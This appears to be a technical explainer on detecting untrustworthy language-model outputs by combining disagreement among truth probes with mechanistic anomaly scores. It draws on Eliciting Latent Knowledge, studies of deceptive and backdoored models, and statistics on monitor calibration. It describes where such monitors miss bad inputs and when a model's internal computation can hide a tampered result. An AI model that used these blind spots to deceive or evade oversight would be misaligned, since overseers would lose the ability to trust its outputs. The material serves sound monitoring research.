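# Combining truth-probe disagreement with mechanistic anomaly scores to detect untrustworthy AI outputs

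## Truth probes, anomaly detection and why one might combine them

People often cannot check a language model's answers themselves, so researchers have built monitors that examine the computation behind an answer rather than its text. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true. A mechanistic anomaly detector flags inputs that the model seems to process differently from inputs people already trust. A hybrid detector would treat disagreement among several truth probes and unfamiliar processing as separate warning signs.

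### The diamond in the vault

Both ideas address a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system searches over many sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for a person to follow. For each sequence, a learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and a model of human judgment rates the forecast. The system then carries out the sequence with the best rating. That sequence could be one in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, while the picture stays perfect.

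To forecast that perfect picture correctly, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the camera would stop showing the real room. In this loose sense it "knows" about the tampering, but the knowledge is latent, meaning that it exists in the computation and not in the output.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. But people can supply reliable answers only for easy scenes, and Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would fit those answers equally well, so training could produce either. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms, so it reports the theft. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from watching the video, so it reports that all is well. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training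 favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

### How a truth probe works

A language model turns each token, a short piece of text, into a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 4,096 of them per token in the main stream at each of its 32 layers.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical recipe for a linear truth probe. They take statements with known truth values ("The city of Paris is in France"), run each one through the model, and record the activations at the last token of one layer. After subtracting the average, they have a vector h for each statement. They then fit a vector of weights w so that

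p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector w is the probe's truth direction. The raw score w · h is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A log-odds score of 0 means even odds, +2 means a probability of about 0.88, and −2 means about 0.12.

A mass-mean probe instead uses the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements as its direction. Contrast-consistent search, an early method by Collin Burns and colleagues, uses no truth labels. It looks for a direction that gives a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores.

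Probes are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements almost exactly backwards. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and then applied them to negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early-layer probes had mostly learned a direction that reverses its meaning when the sentence contains a "not", which testing on plain statements alone would not have revealed.

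### Several readings that fit the same data

A direction that separates true from false training examples may track something else that coincides with truth on those examples, such as what a human would believe or what the model is about to say. Candidate truth features are directions or probes that fit the trusted data, any of which might be the one that tracks truth.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game that shows the problem. The prompt contains a secret bit, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could detect either. On rival trials they are opposites, so a score that ranks those trials by truth with AUROC a must rank them by prescribed answer with AUROC 1 − a.

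In one comparison, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and scored two probes on the same trials. One probe was refitted for each instruction, and the other was fitted once, under a reference instruction. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the fixed probe had 0.986. Further tests on ally data would not have distinguished the probes, but they would often have disagreed on a single rival trial.

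That is the effect a disagreement signal relies on: a number that grows as the candidates give conflicting scores on one input. Jayabahu's argument also contains a warning for anyone who wants to build one. Fitting a "truth" probe and a "prescribed answer" probe on the ally trials is the same calculation, and it returns the same probe twice. The candidates will differ only if something besides the labels pushes them apart, such as a different prompt, a different layer or an explicit penalty on similarity. (The game is also simple. The prompt states the bit outright, so even the good probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt and not anything that deserves the name of belief.)

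Burns conjectured that a very capable model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It is useful for such a model to compute whether a claim is true and, because it learned from human text, whether a human would think so. It would seldom be useful to compute whether one particular celebrity would think so. If there are only a few candidate features, one could list them and use a few extra bits of information to pick out the right one. Burns suggested getting some of that information from hard questions that no human can answer. On these questions, the "what a human would say" feature should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer.

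*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that separate a model's deceptive arguments from its honest ones, removing each direction from the activations before searching for the next. It found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger Qwen and DeepSeek models. This suggests that a search for candidates will not return a short list, though it does not refute Burns, because a network can hold many redundant copies of one signal and deceptive argument is not the same as falsehood. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds that in small models the number of directions depends on what the model knows. The larger the share of facts the model cannot produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full linear probe. A long list makes disagreement harder to use as a signal, because among a hundred noisy candidates some pair will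 probably conflict on almost any input.

### Asking for the normal reason

Paul Christiano's other approach to the vault problem does not search for a truth feature. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from scenes in which the diamond appears safe and really is. In those scenes, something inside the predictor explains why it forecasts a steady image of a diamond. This explanation, the "normal reason", is roughly that the diamond's atoms stay put, so light reflects from them the same way in each frame. When the predictor also forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new scene, the detector should test whether the normal reason still explains the forecast.

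Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but the reason is now that the robber built an object that reflects light as the diamond did. The usual explanation, that the diamond's atoms stayed in place undisturbed, no longer applies, even if the fake is a perfect copy down to the last atom.

Stated more generally, let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on input x, for instance how safe the diamond appears. On the trusted data f varies around its average E[f], and some set of mechanisms explains that variation. For a new input x*, mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] those same mechanisms explain. This separates it from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model can process a strange input in a perfectly normal way, and it can process an innocuous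 one abnormally. (An abnormal reason can be harmless, too.)

The definition depends on a notion of "explanation" that nobody has yet made precise enough to compute for a large network. ARC said so when it proposed the idea, and *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a post by Erik Jenner, calls finding a formal definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC is still working on it. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director names mechanistic explanations, and their use against misalignment, as the core of the agenda.

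### What detectors measure in practice

Working detectors use a statistic instead of the explanation. Jenner's version of the task starts with a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs. The detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. The builder has no labelled anomalies; with them, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning.

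Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many statistics of this kind. A standard one among them is the Mahalanobis distance. It needs the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features move together. The anomaly score of a new input with features x is then

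D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Two features might each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Input A has the values (2, 2) and input B has the values (2, −2). Both are 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but B's Mahalanobis distance is 6.3, compared with 2.1 for A, because B doesn't fit the usual pattern. If the two features are scores from two truth probes, B is an input on which the probes disagree.

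Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs the scores 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.1 and 3.4, and four bad inputs the scores 1.8, 2.9, 4.0 and 6.3. With an alarm threshold of 2.5, it flags one of the five normal inputs (a false alarm rate of 20%) and three of the four bad inputs (a recall of 75%). Raising the threshold to 3.5 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one normal input in which the bad input has the higher score. Here that is 17 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

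This kind of distance measures resemblance, whereas Christiano's question was about reasons. A harmless change of topic can raise the distance, and a bad mechanism can leave it low if the activations look ordinary. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, get closer to the original idea. They nudge the model's weights many times and record how its loss changes on the trusted examples and on the new output. If the losses rise and fall together, the new output probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. They tested this on a small Gemma model with a backdoor, meaning it had been secretly trained to misbehave when given a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than guessing, while their method reached 0.982. Their method takes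 far more compute because each check requires many passes through the model.

### The hope, and the nearest published systems

When the thief in the vault example swaps the diamond, the score from a probe that works like the direct translator should drop, while the score from one that works like the human simulator stays high. Someone who doesn't know which probe is which can still see the gap. The anomaly score should also rise, because the predictor now produces a clean picture by modeling a theft, which is absent from the trusted scenes. Either signal can miss the theft. The probes won't disagree if they all track human opinion, and the anomaly score will stay low if the theft produces activations similar to those from the trusted scenes. Combining the two signals is worthwhile if they tend to fail on different inputs.

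As of early December 2026, no published system appears to use a tested rule to combine several candidate truth features in one model with an anomaly score for the same input. The closest work is *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, in which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) fitted truth probes to pairs of language models and had both probes judge the same claims. They propose sending claims to review when the probes disagree. For claims that both probes accept, they tried several scores for finding shared mistakes, including a Mahalanobis distance on the two models' joint activations.

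The distance did poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.626 for mass-mean probes and 0.571 for logistic ones. Most of that performance came from one collection of simple true and false statements, where it scored close to 0.9. It was at chance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. A simpler score, based on how near the less confident probe was to its decision boundary, reached 0.705 and 0.773 respectively. These results are discouraging for the hybrid but not decisive. The study compares one probe from each of two models, while the hybrid would compare several candidate probes inside one model. The study also measures distance from the centre of a pool of claims, which is a looser standard of normality than a trusted set.

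Other papers cover parts of this combination. *Legible Failures* (2026) predicts errors from disagreement between a probe and the model's own output, but uses no anomaly score. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, computes a Mahalanobis distance on the log-odds of probes from every layer, but does not flag disagreement separately. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines anomaly scores with a classifier, but the classifier is a guard model that rates conversations for safety, not a truth probe. Keenan and colleagues suggest pairing their method with activation-based detectors, perhaps with a low-compute distance check that passes suspicious cases to the more compute-intensive method. They leave measuring how independent the two signals are to future work.

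## Three designs and how their signals overlap

A builder can combine probe disagreement with an anomaly score in three main ways. Each starts with a trusted set of statements with known truth values and k truth probes that all fit it. The safest approach is to split the trusted set into three parts: one to train the probes, one to measure how they normally behave, and one to set the alarm threshold. Probes agree more closely on their training statements than on fresh ones, so measuring normal agreement on the training statements would overestimate it and cause the detector to flag ordinary inputs.

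On an input x, probe i gives a log-odds score sᵢ. Probes can differ in scale, so one might give a typical true statement +2 and another +6 although both classify it as true. To remove such differences, the builder standardises each score:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mᵢ) / dᵢ,

where mᵢ and dᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of probe i's scores on the trusted set.

### Design 1: add disagreement to an anomaly score

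The simplest disagreement signal is the variance of the standardised scores around their average z̄:

V(x) = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / (k − 1).

If three probes give 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, V is 0.02. If the third gives −1.9 instead, V is 3.0. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, scores inputs similarly, by the variance among predictors trained on resampled data. It recommends treating this variance as a proxy for the predictors' uncertainty rather than as a comprehensive anomaly score, which is a reason to combine it with another signal.

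Variance isn't the only option. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, study groups of classifiers and measure disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_JS = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability from classifier i, p̄ is the average probability, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is 0.5. The variance and the divergence behave differently when every classifier is confident. Log-odds of −2 and +2 have the same variance as log-odds of 4 and 8, because both pairs are 4 apart. The divergence is 0.328 for the first pair but only 0.006 for the second, because probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997 give the same verdict. This behaviour is probably better here, since the worry in the vault example is that probes give opposite answers.

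The other ingredient is an anomaly score A(x), such as the Mahalanobis distance of the activations at one layer. The builder standardises both quantities on the trusted set, writes the results as A′ and V′, and adds them:

S(x) = A′(x) + λV′(x).

The last step is to set a threshold on S that only, say, 1% of held-out trusted inputs exceed, and to flag any input above it. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) applies a similar threshold to an ensemble of classifiers, withholding a prediction when its variance exceeds a value chosen on held-out data. The weight λ is harder to choose. Trusted data contain no bad inputs, so the builder cannot check which weight catches the most of them.

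### Design 2: run anomaly detection on the probes

The second design replaces the model's activations with the probes' outputs and looks for unusual combinations of them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run each trusted statement through the model and record every probe's log-odds at every layer. Seven probes at 32 layers give a vector of 224 numbers.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
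3. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance D of its vector from μ.
4. Flag the input if D exceeds a threshold set on held-out trusted statements.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used the first three steps, with one type of probe at a time and a trusted set of easy questions. It reported AUROC, which does not require a threshold. According to a footnote, choosing a threshold may be difficult, because a detector fitted to truthful answers on easy questions should also treat truthful answers on hard questions as normal.

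*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) gives a complete recipe for the fourth step. Its detector has the same structure but uses no truth probes. For each layer, it computes one number measuring how unusual the change in activations from that layer to the next is. The researchers standardise these numbers, fit a covariance matrix to 200 clean examples and compute a Mahalanobis distance across layers. To set the threshold, they score each of the 200 examples using a covariance matrix refitted to the other 199.

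The refitting matters because an example pulls the fitted Gaussian towards itself. If we draw 200 examples with 32 features from a Gaussian and use an ordinary covariance estimate, the examples used in the fit have an average squared distance of 31.8, while new examples from the same distribution average 38.6. A threshold set on the examples used in the fit would therefore be too low for new ones.

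Even with this precaution, Min and colleagues got average false alarm rates of 12.5% to 15.7% on four models, above their target of 10%. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) applies a similar distance to machine-monitoring data and describes its reference threshold as a calibration target, not a guarantee for new normal records.

Besides log-odds, a probe's output has a margin, or distance from the decision boundary. *TriScore* (2026) divides a classifier's margin by the size of its gradient, which approximates the smallest change in the features that would reduce the margin to zero. For a linear probe with weights w, the approximation is exact and equals |s| / ‖w‖.

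The margin, which is the absolute value of the log-odds, can reveal inputs that a Gaussian fitted to the log-odds misses. Suppose true statements in the trusted set score around +4 and false ones around −4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.1. An input with log-odds of 0 sits at the centre of this Gaussian and looks normal, although no trusted statement scores near 0. Its margin is 0, which is four standard deviations below the usual margin of about 4.

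One can also compute separate means for true and false statements and measure an input's distance to the nearer mean. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) does this for a small neural network classifier, using the activations of its last hidden layer. A nonlinear truth probe also has hidden units, which may retain differences between inputs that the final truth score discards.

Johnston and colleagues tried a third kind of internal signal, which they call probe shift. They trained probes to predict the model's answers on trusted data, then estimated how much less accurate each probe would become if they replaced the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its average. To save compute, they used attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients instead of rerunning the model for every change. The effects show which earlier parts of the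 model the probe's score depends on, so they come closer to capturing reasons than the score itself does. The probes predicted the model's answers rather than truth, but by Jayabahu's argument this makes no difference on trusted data where the answers are correct.

### Design 3: keep two alarms and join them with a rule

The third design keeps the two scores separate until the decision. The builder standardises the disagreement and anomaly scores, sets a threshold for each, and chooses a decision rule.

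An AND rule flags an input only when both scores are above their thresholds, while an OR rule flags it when either is. Score fusion adds the scores and applies one threshold to the sum. If the two thresholds are equal, the OR rule in effect applies that threshold to the larger score, and the AND rule applies it to the smaller. The table shows how each design handles four invented inputs, with thresholds of 2 for each score and 3 for the sum.

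| Disagreement | Anomaly score | AND | OR | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.5 | pass | flag | flag |
| 2.1 | 2.2 | flag | flag | flag |
| 1.7 | 1.8 | pass | pass | flag |
| 2.3 | −0.5 | pass | flag | pass |

Only fusion catches the third input, on which both scores are moderately high. It misses the fourth because an unusually low anomaly score offsets the disagreement.

A cascade runs the detector that needs less compute first and the other only when needed. If the second detector examines only the inputs that the first flags, and an alarm requires both, the cascade makes the same decisions as an AND rule with less compute. If the second detector examines the inputs that the first clears, the cascade acts as an OR rule. The builder has to reset the thresholds for each rule, because at fixed thresholds an OR rule raises both recall and false alarms, while an AND rule lowers both.

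*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* combines a guard model's safety score with a Mahalanobis distance by multiplying the distance by a weight, λ, and adding the two. The weight is needed because the distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the safety scores are much smaller. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false alarm rate. This avoids tuning on the unfamiliar failures that the detector is supposed to find, but it requires labelled examples of familiar ones. A builder with only trusted data would have to use a cruder method, such as standardising both scores and weighting them equally.

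### The distance on probe scores already contains disagreement

Designs 1 and 2 look different, but for linear combinations of the same probe scores they overlap almost completely. Take two probes with standardised scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r on the trusted set. Their covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and r elsewhere. Inverting it gives

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

The sum z₁ + z₂ has variance 2(1 + r), the difference z₁ − z₂ has variance 2(1 − r), and the two are uncorrelated. So the squared distance splits into a part for each:

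D² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2(1 + r)) + (z₁ − z₂)² / (2(1 − r)).

The second part is the squared disagreement divided by its normal variance. When the probes usually agree, that variance is small, so a disagreement adds a lot to the squared distance. With r = 0.9, scores of (1, 1) give a squared distance of 1.05, while scores of (1, −1) give 20.

The same thing happens with more probes. If every pair among k probes has correlation r, then

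D² = k z̄² / (1 + (k − 1)r) + (k − 1)V / (1 − r),

where V is the variance from Design 1. Adding λV to this squared distance only increases the weight on a term that is already there. With two probes and r = 0.9, the weight on V is 10, and a λ of 5 would raise it to 15. The extra 5 brings in no new information about the input.

Euclidean distance has a similar problem when features are correlated, because it counts two copies of the same signal twice. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) switched to Mahalanobis distance to remove this double counting from its six-feature score. Adding a disagreement term to that score afterwards reintroduces some of the double counting.

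Replacing z₁ and z₂ with their average and their difference doesn't help either, because every input keeps the same score. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* that an exact Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features.

Unlike the plain variance, the distance accounts for which disagreements are normal. Scores of (1, −1) give 20 for a pair with r = 0.9 but only 2.5 for a pair with r = 0.2. This matters for early-layer probes such as those Poulis and colleagues found, whose scores reverse when a sentence contains a "not". If the trusted set includes enough negated sentences, the covariance reflects how often these probes conflict with the others, and the distance gives the conflict less weight.

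A formula in Yi and colleagues also shows how anomalies without any consistent direction affect the distance. Suppose an abnormal process adds independent noise with variance 1 to each of the two scores but leaves their averages unchanged. The expected squared distance rises by

1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 − r).

For r = 0.9, the sum contributes 0.5 and the difference contributes 10, so random disruption of two closely correlated probes shows up almost entirely as disagreement.

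Bernardino and Aparicio found similar double counting. Rearranging their definition of D_JS gives H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + D_JS, so the entropy of a group's average prediction already includes the members' disagreement. On synthetic data, they ranked predictions for human review by a fitted combination of that entropy and the variance of the log-odds. The combination caught only a few more errors than entropy alone, and in several settings it caught fewer.

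They also proved that, in a simple Gaussian model, disagreement adds information beyond the average log-odds only if the members are noisier on some kinds of input than on others. With M members, the extra information is at most proportional to 1/M. Adding members makes it easier to tell that an input is of a noisier kind, but the members' individual noise also averages out, so knowing the kind of input helps less in predicting whether the average is wrong. The result assumes that this noise is independent across members, which is doubtful for probes that read the same activations.

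### Unstable correlations and covariance shrinkage

Candidate truth probes tend to have an r close to 1, because each is fitted to the same labels on the same trusted data. This makes Design 2 sensitive to small changes in r, since its disagreement term divides by 1 − r. Scores of (1, −1) give a squared distance of 100 when r is 0.98, 200 when it is 0.99 and 400 when it is 0.995. If two probes are exact copies, r is 1 and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

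Suppose the true correlation is 0.99 and the builder estimates it from 50 trusted statements. By a standard approximation, the estimate will fall between 0.982 and 0.994 about 95% of the time. Across that range, the squared distance for (1, −1) varies from 113 to 354, while for (1, 1) it stays at about 1.0. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore affects the part of the score that measures disagreement.

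High correlation also makes the detector very sensitive to harmless changes. When r is 0.99, a gap of 0.6 between two standardised scores gives a squared distance of at least 18. If scores on normal inputs are Gaussian, only 1% of those inputs would exceed 9.2. A new topic that slightly shifts one probe's score could therefore trigger the detector.

Covariance shrinkage reduces the problem by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one. For standardised scores, the mixture is

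Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + αI,

where I is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and α lies between 0 and 1. This leaves the variances alone and multiplies every correlation by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, an estimated correlation of 0.99 becomes 0.891, and the squared distance for (1, −1) falls from 200 to 18. The range caused by the sample of 50 shrinks from 113–354 to about 17–19.

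Shrinkage improves stability but gives disagreement less weight. After heavy shrinkage, adding a separate disagreement term may be a sensible way to restore some of that weight, although the term still measures nothing new.

The usual way to choose α is the Ledoit–Wolf method, which estimates from the data how much mixing will bring the matrix closest to the true covariance on average. Min and colleagues used it because 200 examples give a poor covariance estimate for 28 to 48 layers. Shrinkage matters more for the 224 probe scores in the earlier example, because without it 200 statements would give a matrix with no inverse.

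α is worth reporting, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* does. In one of its comparisons, α was 0.79. At that setting, a correlation of 0.9 drops to 0.19, and scores of (1, −1) and (1, 1) give squared distances of 2.5 and 1.7, so a detector with that much shrinkage hardly measures disagreement.

Principal component analysis (PCA), another common remedy, keeps only the directions in which the trusted data vary most. This is risky here because, for two probes correlated at r = 0.95, the sum accounts for 97.5% of the total variance, so keeping only the top component would delete their disagreement. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports a related trade-off in a robot-inspection system, where shrinkage and PCA made the Mahalanobis distance more stable but blurred distinctions.

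Some of the correlation between truth probes arises because both separate true statements from false ones. Fitting a separate mean to each class removes that part. Suppose two probes both score true statements around +4 and false ones around −4, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 inside each class. The correlation is 0.96 over all statements but only 0.3 with separate means, which makes the estimate much less fragile. An input that scores +4 on one probe and −4 on the other still stands out, since its squared distance is 70 with separate means, compared with 46 for the single Gaussian.

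### One direction among thousands

The overlap is less obvious when the anomaly score uses the model's full activations. Let y = h − μ be an input's activations minus their average on trusted data. The disagreement between two linear probes on the same layer is v · y, where v is the difference between their weight vectors after standardising, so it is the input's position along a single direction in activation space.

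On the trusted set its variance is vᵀΣv. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(v · y)² / (vᵀΣv) ≤ yᵀ Σ⁻¹ y.

The full squared Mahalanobis distance is always at least as large as the squared z-score of the disagreement.

The inequality holds only if both sides use the same unshrunk covariance and the probes are linear. If the probes use different layers, it holds for the distance computed on those layers' concatenated activations, but not for the distance computed on one layer.

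An input with a huge disagreement must therefore have a large full distance too. The disagreement signal can still add information, because how large a distance is depends on what is normal. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the squared distance has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.

Suppose an input's disagreement is five standard deviations from normal but everything else about it is ordinary. The disagreement direction then contributes 25 to the squared distance instead of its usual average of 1, which raises the total by 24, or about 0.27 of the total's standard deviation. The full distance would separate such inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.57, while the disagreement z-score alone would separate them almost perfectly.

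Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) observed this kind of dilution in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, they tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar set with different categories. The two sets differed clearly along the 120 directions with the most variance but hardly at all along the rest. The uninformative directions outweighed the useful ones, and the AUROC was 0.75. In a toy dataset where only one dimension carried any signal, it was 0.83.

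Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the data. Directions that do not distinguish the classes contribute about equally to both distances, so their contributions mostly cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.81 on the photographs and to 1.00 on the toy data.

With "true" and "false" as the classes, the same subtraction would concentrate a detector on directions related to truth. It would also remove much of its ability to notice anything else. (In preliminary tests, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified version of the relative distance did poorly on their language models.)

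Variance alone does not reliably identify the directions that matter for detection. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over uncorrelated directions, with each term divided by that direction's variance. In one of their vision models, the low-variance directions contributed most to detection, but in others, detection needed nearly the whole range. Truth probes offer another way to choose directions, and adding a separate disagreement term is a bet that bad inputs will differ from normal ones along those few directions.

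Pooling several sets of features can also dilute a signal. *Vmem-φ* (2026), a detector for networks whose units communicate in pulses, scores the deepest layer separately because averaging over all layers can hide a deviation confined to one. It also treats unusually low distances as anomalous, which makes sense in 4,096 dimensions, where a squared distance of 3,500 is more than six standard deviations below the mean. A detector that looks only for high values would rate that distance as extremely normal.

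### What the probes leave out

The full distance can detect activation changes that leave every linear probe's score the same. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, twenty probes measure at most 20 independent directions, so the activations can change along at least 4,076 others without affecting any score.

Suppose an abnormal process makes the activations vary 10% more in every direction. The expected squared distance rises by 21%, from 4,096 to 4,956, which is 9.5 standard deviations above normal. The disagreement also varies 10% more, but that is almost impossible to notice on a single input. The full distance is therefore good at detecting many small changes at once, while the disagreement signal is suited to detecting one large change along the direction it measures.

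*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) proposes that anomalies often show up in directions the classifier does not need. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* reports something similar about its guard model. The activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and Mahalanobis distance helped most on failures far from that line.

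These calculations suggest a cleaner way to build the two alarms in Design 3. For linear probes on one layer, the full squared distance equals the squared distance of the probe scores plus the squared distance of the residual left after linearly regressing the activations on those scores. One alarm can use the first part and the other the second, so they don't count the same evidence twice. If the trusted activations are Gaussian, the two parts are independent on normal inputs. They may not be independent on bad inputs, because one abnormal process can disturb both or neither.

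## What probability theory says about two alarms

The value of a second alarm depends on how often it fires on the same inputs as the first. If the two fire together on normal inputs even slightly more often than they would by chance, most of the benefit of requiring both can disappear.

### How often two alarms coincide

Suppose one alarm fires on a share p₁ of some group of inputs and another fires on a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between the two yes/no outcomes, which is 0 if the alarms are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Both fire on a share

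P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the two alarms fire on shares p₁ and p₂ of the group. If they were independent, both would fire on a share p₁p₂. The excess is the difference between the actual share, P(both), and p₁p₂. An AND rule flags an output only when both alarms fire, so it flags a share P(both) of the group. An OR rule flags an output when at least one alarm fires, so it flags a share p₁ + p₂ − P(both).

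Whatever ρ is, P(both) must stay within the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two detectors with error rates of 10% and 5%. They err together on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on 5% if their errors overlap completely. The ratio between these two figures is larger for rarer events. Two alarms that each fire on 1% of normal inputs fire together on 0.01% of them if they are independent, but could fire together on 1%, a hundred times as many.

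When both alarms have the same rate p and one has fired, the other fires with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, that is about 31%, compared with 1% when ρ = 0.

The correlation between two alarms has to be calculated separately for normal and bad inputs. For example, if a test set is half bad and half normal, and two alarms each have 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate and are independent within each half, their correlation over the whole set is 0.41. This correlation arises because both alarms fire more often on bad inputs, and it doesn't measure whether they make the same mistakes.

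The two correlations also have different effects. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe these effects for medical tests in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Sick patients correspond to bad inputs and healthy patients to normal ones. If the tests are positively correlated among healthy patients, an AND rule produces more false alarms and an OR rule produces fewer. If they are positively correlated among sick patients, an AND rule has higher recall and an OR rule has lower recall.

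A builder can roughly estimate the correlation between the two alarms on normal inputs from held-out trusted data. If each alarm has a 1% false alarm rate and the two are independent, both should fire on about 1 of 10,000 trusted inputs. A correlation of ρ = 0.3 would raise that to about 31, which is easy to notice, but ρ = 0.01 would raise it only to about 2, which looks the same as independence. The builder has no data on bad inputs, so only the Fréchet bounds are certain for them. If each alarm has 60% recall, the AND rule catches between 20% and 60% of bad inputs and the OR rule catches between 60% and 100%.

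### A million inputs

Suppose 100 of a million inputs are bad, and each alarm has 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. One alarm alone catches 60 bad inputs and also flags about 10,000 normal ones, so about one in every 168 flagged inputs is bad.

If the two alarms' errors are independent, an AND rule catches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the bad inputs, or 36 out of 100. It wrongly flags 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the normal inputs, or about 100 out of a million. More than a quarter of its flags are now correct.

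If the alarms have a correlation of 0.3 on normal inputs, they coincide on

0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307

of those inputs, which gives about 3,070 false flags. The reviewer is back to one bad input in every 86 flags. Even ρ = 0.01, too small to detect with 10,000 trusted inputs, doubles the false flags from 100 to 199.

| Rule | ρ, normal inputs | ρ, bad inputs | Bad inputs caught | False flags |
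|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | – | – | 60 | 10,000 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 36 | 100 |
| AND | 0.3 | 0 | 36 | 3,070 |
| AND | 0.3 | 0.3 | 43 | 3,070 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 84 | 19,900 |
| OR | 0.3 | 0 | 84 | 16,930 |
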